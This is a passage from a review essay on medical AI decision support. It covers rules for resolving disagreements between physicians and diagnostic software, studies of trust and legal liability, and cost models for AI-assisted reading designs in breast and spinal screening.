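The hospital also has to define disagreement. Kempt and Nagel's rule applies when the software "contradicts" the physician, but their introduction refers to opinions that deviate "too far". In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 rarely listed all three of a physician's diagnoses without having seen them. If any difference between the lists counted as disagreement, almost every patient would need another physician. It would be more practical to count only differences that would change the patient's care.

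### When senior doctors broke the tie

The rule also relies on the second physician to judge fairly between a colleague and a program. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 of the records, and the study includes two sets of disputed cases.

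The larger set contains 161 cases in which the models differed most from the ward doctors who had treated the patient. The specialists made their own diagnosis before reviewing the ward doctors' or a model's. This design is close to Kempt and Nagel's rule with a blinded second physician.

The smaller set contains 20 cases, ten from internal medicine and ten from paediatrics, in which the models as a group differed most from the specialists. The two most senior panels diagnosed these patients again to break the tie. The panels could see both the specialists' and the models' diagnoses.

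Bassett and colleagues report average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how well each side's answers matched the deciding panel's, but they do not report how many of the 20 cases each side won.

| | Ward doctors against models | Specialists against models |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases | 161 | 20 |
| Did the deciding panel see both answers first? | No | Yes |
| Doctors' average score | 2.39 | 2.57 |
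| Average score of the ten models | 3.01 | 2.93 |
| Score of the best model, GPT-5.1 | 3.28 | 3.29 |

The deciding doctors were closer to the models than to the specialists in both sets. In the 20 tie-breaker cases, nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists, but only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had more than a 95% probability of being truly better. In the London and Stockholm screening studies, however, the arbiters sided more often with the human, so tie-breakers have no fixed bias that a hospital could correct for.

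The 20 cases do not show that the models are better than specialists in general, because the researchers picked cases on which the two had already disagreed. The senior panels may also have anchored on an answer they saw, and the study had no blinded panel for comparison. Three language models did the scoring and might favour answers written like their own, although none favoured its own diagnoses.

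In the larger set, the ward doctors made their diagnoses under everyday pressure, while the models had a tidy record of the whole admission. Still, that set is the better evidence for the rule, because the specialists judged each case before seeing either side's answer. A hospital could copy this by having the second physician record a diagnosis before discussing the case with the first.

Neither side scored close to 5, as one would expect if both were often partly right or both wrong. Some of the shortfall comes from strict marking, since human experts scored the models' answers about a point higher.

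The tie-breaks also supported the idea that disagreement is informative, because while analysing them the researchers discovered that the models had received the radiology reports as images too small to read. They reran every case with legible reports, which raised the models' scores by about 6% on average. The scores in the table come from the second run, but the researchers seem to have chosen the 20 cases from the first, so some of the original disagreements may have occurred because the models could not read a report.

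A panel of two specialists cost about $40 per case reviewed, and a model cost at most about 50 cents. If such a panel settled every disagreement, it would add an average of $4 per patient when 10% of cases were disputed and $12 when 30% were, as in the prostate study.

### How another opinion changes trust in the software

A second physician's opinion may also change how much the first relies on the software. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied this effect in three experiments with online workers. Each worker decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a program that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw another person's opinion on every review.

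Seeing another opinion made people less likely to follow the program, whether it was right or wrong. In the first experiment, one group saw opinions that matched the program's about three quarters of the time. This group accepted wrong advice 12 percentage points less often but rejected right advice 6 points more often. Its accuracy did not change significantly. With effects of this size, another opinion improves accuracy only if the program is right less than about two thirds of the time.

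The quality of the other opinion seemed to matter little. Another group saw opinions that, by calculation, were right about only 42% of the reviews, worse than guessing, and this group's reliance on the program fell the most. In the second experiment, attributing the opinions to a person rather than to another program made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, people saw another opinion only if they asked for it, and just over a third ever did. Lu and colleagues compared 31 of those who asked with similar people who had no such option. The 31 accepted 47% of the wrong advice, compared with 61% in the other group, and did not reject significantly more of the right advice. The result is promising, but it comes from a small group that chose to ask, and it held only when the other opinions usually agreed with the program.

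The rule of disagreement likewise brings in another opinion for only some cases. If the second physician wrongly sides with the first, both may become more confident in rejecting correct AI advice. Specialists discussing a patient should do better than online workers who saw only "positive" or "negative" from a stranger. Lu and colleagues suggest showing the reasons behind the other opinion, which two physicians would naturally share in discussion.

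### The legal risk of disagreeing

Kempt and Nagel assume that physicians will disagree with software when they think it is wrong, but the law may discourage them from doing so. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) describes experiments that Michael Bernstein of Brown University led with mock jurors. The main study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

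The participants considered hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. If AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They sided with the patient less often if the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bernstein warned that missing something AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

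Other American experiments had similar results. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice before a patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject such advice. They also note that in some countries court-appointed experts decide liability instead of jurors. Real juries may also decide differently from mock jurors judging an invented case, and there are few legal precedents.

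Fear of a lawsuit could still push physicians to agree with the software. Following a false alert usually leads to an unnecessary test, whereas ignoring a correct one leaves a record that the software warned the physician. Even a physician who is fairly sure an alert is wrong therefore has a reason to order the test as legal protection, a practice known as defensive medicine.

Such pressure could undermine the rule of disagreement. Kempt and Nagel want physicians to make their own diagnosis before consulting the software, but a worried physician might look at the software's answer first, or change the diagnosis to match it. No disagreement would then appear in the record, so nobody would call another physician. If a second physician were called, they would have the same reason to side with an alert. Mock jurors were also more lenient when the software had missed the same abnormality as the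 physician, so physicians have less to fear from shared mistakes, which the rule can't catch.

This pressure does not seem to have been the main influence in screening so far. The panel in Aberdeen rejected nearly all the software's alerts, although Scottish readers may worry less about lawsuits than American ones.

The rule might also protect physicians, since a record that a colleague had independently rejected the alert would probably help in court. The closest evidence is *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an experiment with 282 people that again involved a missed brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that a second look may not help if the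 AI also missed the abnormality.

Telling jurors how often the software is wrong also made them less likely to find against the radiologist. In Aberdeen, more than 99% of the alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis at the time. A juror who heard only about one missed cancer would not know how often dismissing an alert was reasonable.

The American Medical Association has proposed a framework for dividing liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November 2026 it also called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

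If developers shared liability for the software's mistakes, a physician could follow its answer without being solely liable, which would weaken the argument for calling another physician. Kempt and Nagel consider a similar objection, that societies tolerate the risk of side effects from medicines and have rules for compensating people who are harmed. They reply that, without reasons, deciding in favour of one side does not resolve a disagreement about a patient.

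## What the designs cost, and what happens when the software is bad

In *Artificial Intelligence as Supporting Reader in Breast Screening*, Ng, Glocker and colleagues (2023) proposed using software as a supporting reader to save work. As in Kempt and Nagel's rule, a second human reads a case only when the software's reading differs from the first human's. An arbiter decides only if the two humans disagree.

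An independent reader sends every disagreement to the arbiter instead. This saves more ordinary reads but requires more arbitrations, so which design is cheaper depends on what an arbitration costs. The two designs also fail differently when the software is bad.

### Spinal X-rays scored three ways

*The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025), by Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues at the drug company Novartis, compared both designs with double reading by humans. It used X-rays from MEASURE I, a trial of secukinumab for an inflammatory disease that can fuse the spine. Radiologists score 24 corners of the vertebrae from 0 (normal) to 3 (joined by bone to the next vertebra), so a patient's total can range from 0 to 72.

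The software was mediocre. It classified 65% of corners correctly, averaged across the four possible scores, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers simulated how often each design would need a second human and an arbiter.

| | Second human read | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 100% | 48.92% |
| Software as independent reader | 0% | 59.83% |
| Software as supporting reader | 59.83% | 39.17% |

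All three designs include a first human read. If one arbitration costs as much as *a* ordinary reads, the rest of the cost per patient is:

- **Two humans:** 1 + 0.4892*a*
- **Independent reader:** 0.5983*a*
- **Supporting reader:** 0.5983 + 0.3917*a*

| One arbitration costs | Two humans | Independent reader | Supporting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 read | 1.49 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 3 reads | 2.47 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
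| 5 reads | 3.45 | 2.99 | 2.56 |
| 10 reads | 5.89 | 5.98 | 4.52 |

The supporting reader becomes cheaper than the independent one when *a* passes 0.5983 / (0.5983 − 0.3917), or about 2.9. When *a* passes about 9.2, the independent reader costs more than two humans. The supporting reader costs about 20% less than two humans whatever an arbitration costs, because it cuts both ordinary reads and arbitrations by about a fifth.

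These percentages depend on a strict definition of disagreement. In the trial, only the 5% of cases with the largest differences between readers went to adjudication, compared with nearly half in the simulation. A looser rule would change the costs and the break-even point.

### Why the extra reader pays off sooner in screening

Ng and colleagues simulated their design on 280,594 screening examinations from seven sites in two countries. The software and the first reader disagreed in 35,199 of them (13%). With an independent reader, all of these would go to an arbiter. With a supporting reader, a second human would read them first, and only 5,056 (2% of all examinations) would still need an arbiter. By these counts, the supporting reader is cheaper if an arbitration costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a read.

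Both results follow from one formula:

**break-even weight = 1 / (1 − share of second reads that still need arbitration)**

That share was 14% for the mammograms and 65% for the spinal X-rays. Two people agree more easily on whether to recall a woman than on the sum of 24 scores. The supporting reader would have the advantage even in Aberdeen, where an arbitration takes only about twice as long as a read.

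A closely related simulation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, found that using AI as an independent reader would raise arbitrations from 3.3% to 12.3% and cut human work by 30.0–44.8%. The lower saving corresponds to four reads per arbitration and the higher to one. With the supporting reader's rates, the saving would be about 44% in both cases.

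The second human's job would change, though, because they would see only disputed cases. The simulation used decisions from ordinary double reading, and Ng and colleagues call for research on how the change would affect second readers. The role is close to an arbiter's, and if each disputed read took as long as an arbitration, this design would lose its cost advantage over the independent reader.

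### Random scores

Chen and colleagues at Novartis tested what happens when software fails by replacing their program with one that gave every corner a random score from 0 to 3. The average patient's total had been about 10 in all three designs with the working program, but the random scores raised it to 18.90 in the independent design.

The error arises because the independent design includes the software's score in the final result. A random program averages 1.5 per corner, or 36 per patient. If the final result averages the scores from the first reader, the software and an arbiter, it is (10 + 36 + 10) / 3, or about 18.7.

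The supporting design stayed accurate because only human scores count towards its result. But a random total almost never matches the first reader's, so a second human had to read nearly every patient, and the design lost its saving.

Much of the independent design's bias therefore comes from the averaging. Discarding the software's score after arbitration would avoid most of it, but the study did not test this. In breast screening, where the arbiter's yes or no is final, bad software reading independently would instead send the arbiters many false flags. The supporting design would send those flags to ordinary readers first. That would have helped in London's live test, where the software at first recalled more than twice as many women as the human readers.

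The researchers also applied the designs, using the software trained on MEASURE I, to PREVENT, a second trial of the same drug in patients with milder disease. More than 90% of these patients had a total score of zero. The independent design overestimated the average starting score in both arms (1.18 and 1.31, compared with 0.74 and 0.84 in the original results), while the supporting design came close (0.73 and 0.77).

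The independent design also made the results much noisier. Among patients taking the drug, the standard deviation of the two-year change was 0.53 with two human readers, 0.72 with the supporting reader and 1.51 with the independent one. Because the number of patients a trial needs rises with the square of the standard deviation, a trial with the independent reader would need eight to nine times as many patients to detect the same effect. Recruiting them would cost far more than the trial saved on human reading.

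All three designs gave the same result as the original trials, that the drug made no significant difference to the spinal score over two years. This agreement is a weak test of the designs, because noise makes real differences harder to find, and even a useless reader would probably have found none. A trial in which the drug clearly slowed the damage would be a better test. The data set was also small, because the software could extract vertebrae for only 282 of MEASURE I's 361 patients.

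### A program that calls everything normal

The other bad program in the Novartis study scored every corner zero. This harmed the averages less, because about 80% of corners were normal. But this failure is more worrying for the supporting design, because such a program agrees with the first reader about every healthy patient. In PREVENT, it would have removed about 90% of second reads while contributing nothing.

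The same could happen in screening. In the English records of 805,206 women, first readers cleared about 95%. Supporting-reader software that cleared everyone would agree with all of those decisions and so remove about 95% of second reads. Ng and colleagues report 87% for real software. The software that cleared everyone could also miss the 8.9% of cancers that only the second reader had flagged. A large reduction in second reads is therefore not evidence that the software works.

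This fault reduces the workload, as falling scores do in a deferral system, so staff may not notice it. A service would have to track how often the software recommends recall and regularly test it on images with known cancers. It would also need enough readers to return to double reading when a fault appears.

### The price of a read

The designs' costs in money depend on the price of a human read, and economic models differ widely on it. The table compares four:

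- Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, used figures from a hospital in Linköping.
- Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, modelled the UK programme.
- Wild, Yi and colleagues, in *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, a conference abstract from a consultancy, modelled England's.
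- Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, modelled American screening, where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

| Model | One human read | Software per screen | Software as a share of one read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyth and colleagues | €2.70 | €1.90 | 70% |
| Hill and Roadevin | £25.11 | £5.91 | 24% |
| Wild and colleagues | £4.83 | £4.72 | 98% |
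| Ahsen and colleagues | $167.04 | $5.96–$42.59 | 4–25% |

In the London study of second-reader replacement, the software saved human work as long as an arbitration took less work than about 25 reads. Including the software's price lowers that limit to 19 reads with Hill and Roadevin's prices and 7 with the Swedish prices. With Wild and colleagues' prices, the limit falls to 0.6 of a read, so replacing the second reader would cost more than it saved.

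The £25.11 looks too high. Hill and Roadevin put a radiologist's average salary at £113,962. At 1,650 working hours a year, £25.11 would pay for more than 20 minutes of a radiologist's time, but Norwegian radiologists average 41 seconds per read. Locum fees and overheads can explain only part of the gap. If a read cost £4.83 and the software £5.91, replacing one reader with software would add £1.08 to the cost of each screen.

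Other models tend to leave out the cost of computing, governance and the staff who introduce and oversee the software. Hill and Roadevin's £5.91 per mammogram includes £3.89 for these, based on a National Health Service pilot. That is nearly twice the £2.02 licence fee, which they took from a different product because the one they modelled had no published price. At the programme's 1.95 million mammograms a year, the £3.89 would come to about £7.6 million.

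### Time saved on reading and spent on recalls

Reading mammograms is a small part of a breast radiologist's job. For *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres, which have the equivalent of 70.7 full-time radiologists. Double reading of about 247,000 mammograms took 6.5 radiologist-years. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 radiologist-years, or less than 5% of the total workload.

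Extra recalls could easily use up that time. The Norwegian estimates are one minute for a read, 12.5 minutes of combined staff time for a consensus meeting and an hour for assessing a recalled woman. Replacing one reader therefore saves 100 minutes for every 100 women screened. The four extra arbitrations per 100 women in the London study would use 50 of those minutes, and fewer than two extra recalls would use all 100.

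Leaving low-scoring mammograms unread allows more room for extra recalls. With Norway's reading times, assessment times and recall rates, the approach in the Spanish trial that Allegretto describes would save about 133 minutes of reading per 100 women and add about 29 minutes of recall assessments.

### Do the extra cancers pay for the software?

Several models cover women's whole lives and count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) uses such a model for an American product that assists the radiologist. The table compares its results with those of the European models.

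| Model | What changes | QALYs gained per 1,000 women | Change in lifetime cost per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyth and colleagues | Triage instead of double reading | 10.8 | −€59,320 |
| Hill and Roadevin | Software replaces one reader | 0.19 | −£31,070 |
| Hill and Roadevin | Software replaces both readers | 0.09 | −£159,550 |
| Hill and Roadevin | Software added to two readers | 0.23 | +£72,790 |
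| Wild and colleagues | Software replaces the second reader | 2.1 | −£8,190 |
| *Long-Term Outcomes* | Software added to usual screening | 3.09 | +$936,430 |

The largest health gain, in the Swedish model, depends on early results from the MASAI triage trial. Lyth and colleagues modelled Linköping's version, in which two radiologists read the 30% of mammograms with the highest scores. Over a lifetime of screening, this saved €20,703 in reading costs per 1,000 women, but the software licence cost €20,840. Overall, screening became €552 more expensive. All of the financial gain came from treating cancers at an earlier stage.

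That gain depends on the model's assumption that every extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halves the interval cancer rate. MASAI's final results do not support this. Even at the most favourable end of the trial's plausible range, the rate would be only 35% lower, so the model probably overstates both the health gain and the saving.

MASAI's own rule, which assigns two readers only to exams with the highest score, would have made screening €5,394 cheaper instead of €552 more expensive. A service could therefore save a little money on screening alone, but not the €59,320 in the table.

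Hill and Roadevin took their accuracy figures from ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial of the independent reader. They conclude that replacing both readers is almost certain to be the best value for money. However, the estimated effect on health ranges from a loss of 0.77 QALYs per 1,000 women to a gain of 0.94, so their conclusion depends on the money saved by removing human reads. If a human read cost £4.83 instead of £25.11, most of that saving would disappear.

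The value of more sensitive software also depends on overdiagnosis. Wild and colleagues calculated the highest price per screen worth paying. That price rises with the software's sensitivity if every extra cancer it finds would otherwise have become an interval cancer, but falls if none would have, because the programme then pays to treat cancers without preventing any later ones. Across all the accuracy levels they tried, the price ranged from £1.37 to £162.61.

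The American product is poor value because it does not reduce the number of readings. Over a lifetime of screening, it prevented 49 false alarms and 0.13 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women, but each QALY gained cost $303,279. The extra cost would have to fall by about two thirds to meet the common American limit of $100,000 per QALY. Part of the extra cost comes from treating non-invasive cancers, which the software detected 21% more often.

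In Singapore, software reading alone missed fewer cancers than double reading (85 versus 144), but it led to 4,097 false positives and raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that using software to assist human readers was better value.

### Missed cancers as a legal cost

The model by Ahsen and colleagues takes the viewpoint of an American healthcare organisation that receives a fixed payment per patient and wants to keep its costs down. It compares three strategies. Radiologists can read everything, software can decide everything (automation), or software can clear the least suspicious mammograms and pass the rest to a radiologist (delegation). The expected cost per woman is the sum of four terms:

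**software fee + (chance of a human read × price of a read) + (chance of a recall × price of follow-up) + (chance of a missed cancer × legal cost)**

Follow-up costs between $1,224 and $2,612, and the legal cost of a missed cancer is $756,156 or $1,157,866. With the lower follow-up cost and the higher legal cost, having radiologists read everything would cost about $496 per woman: $167 for reading, $117 for follow-up and $212 for missed cancers.

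Radiologists alone are the cheapest choice when they are very accurate and the software is weak. Delegation is cheapest when neither is clearly better. Automation is cheapest once the software passes a certain level of accuracy, which is higher where radiologists are better. Cheaper software makes delegation more attractive relative to radiologists alone, and lower legal costs make it more attractive relative to both alternatives. If courts punished software's mistakes more heavily than humans', organisations would keep more radiologists, and Ahsen and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could use this to slow automation.

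Ahsen and colleagues tested the strategies on 25,657 mammograms scored by 18 programs from a contest. Delegation to the best program cut the cost per woman from $497.92 to $343.69, or 31%. When software and legal costs were higher, the saving was 17.5%, and only the four best programs were worth using. They based the software's price on the contest's prize money, not on what a hospital would pay.

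The estimated savings are fragile. To match the cancer rate in the general population, the researchers removed most of the cancers from the data. That would leave about 32 in each sample, so one more missed cancer would add $30 to $46 to the average cost per woman. They also chose the software's cutoffs using the same samples they used to measure the savings.

Two of the inputs look wrong, with opposite effects on the result. The legal costs are compensation payments, so the calculation appears to assume that every missed cancer leads to a successful lawsuit. If fewer than about one in six missed cancers led to a payment, having radiologists read everything could never be the cheapest strategy under the model's own rules. The cancer rate of 1.27 per 1,000 is far too low for screening. The American radiologists studied by Lehman and colleagues detected 4.1 per 1,000, and a higher rate makes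 each cleared mammogram riskier.

The model also counts harm to patients only when the organisation has to pay for it. A hospital could follow it and save money by missing cancers that rarely lead to lawsuits.

### Software before or after the specialist

Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, put a cost on the patient's harm instead. In their model, a gatekeeper program sees the patient first and refers only those it flags to a specialist. As a second opinion, the program sees every patient after the specialist. The cost to minimise is:

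**(chance of a missed diagnosis × its cost) + (chance of unnecessary treatment × its cost)**

The specialist makes the final decision but anchors on whichever opinion came first. When the two opinions differ, the specialist's chance of switching to the second depends on how common the disease is and how often each source gives false positives or false negatives.

Under their assumptions, a second opinion never misses more disease than a gatekeeper, and a gatekeeper never causes more unnecessary treatment than a second opinion. The better choice therefore depends on the patient's risk. In one of their examples, the software has 97% sensitivity and 62% specificity, the specialist has 77% and 95%, and a missed diagnosis costs 150 units against 50 for unnecessary treatment. Their formulas give these expected costs per patient:

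| Risk of disease before any test | No software | Gatekeeper | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 33% | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 21.7 | 23.2 | 11.5 |

For low-risk patients, the gatekeeper prevents many false alarms and misses few cases, because few of these patients have the disease. The second opinion catches much of what the specialist missed when risk is high. Dai and Singh emphasise that using software can be worse than using none for patients in between. In this example, that happens only at risks between 31% and 35%, and the differences are tiny.

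They also applied the model to records of 210 eye patients, 47 of whom had glaucoma, assuming that specialists would catch only 60% of cases. When a missed diagnosis cost three times as much as unnecessary treatment, using a highly sensitive program as a second opinion cut expected costs by 38–68% compared with no software. When the two errors cost the same, the gatekeeper design did better, with savings of 25–45%. The software would help less if specialists missed fewer cases, and using it for every patient could then make results worse.

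The model assigns no cost to the software or the specialist. In practice, a gatekeeper also saves a specialist's appointment for every patient it clears, so it would remain the cheaper choice at somewhat higher risks than these examples suggest.
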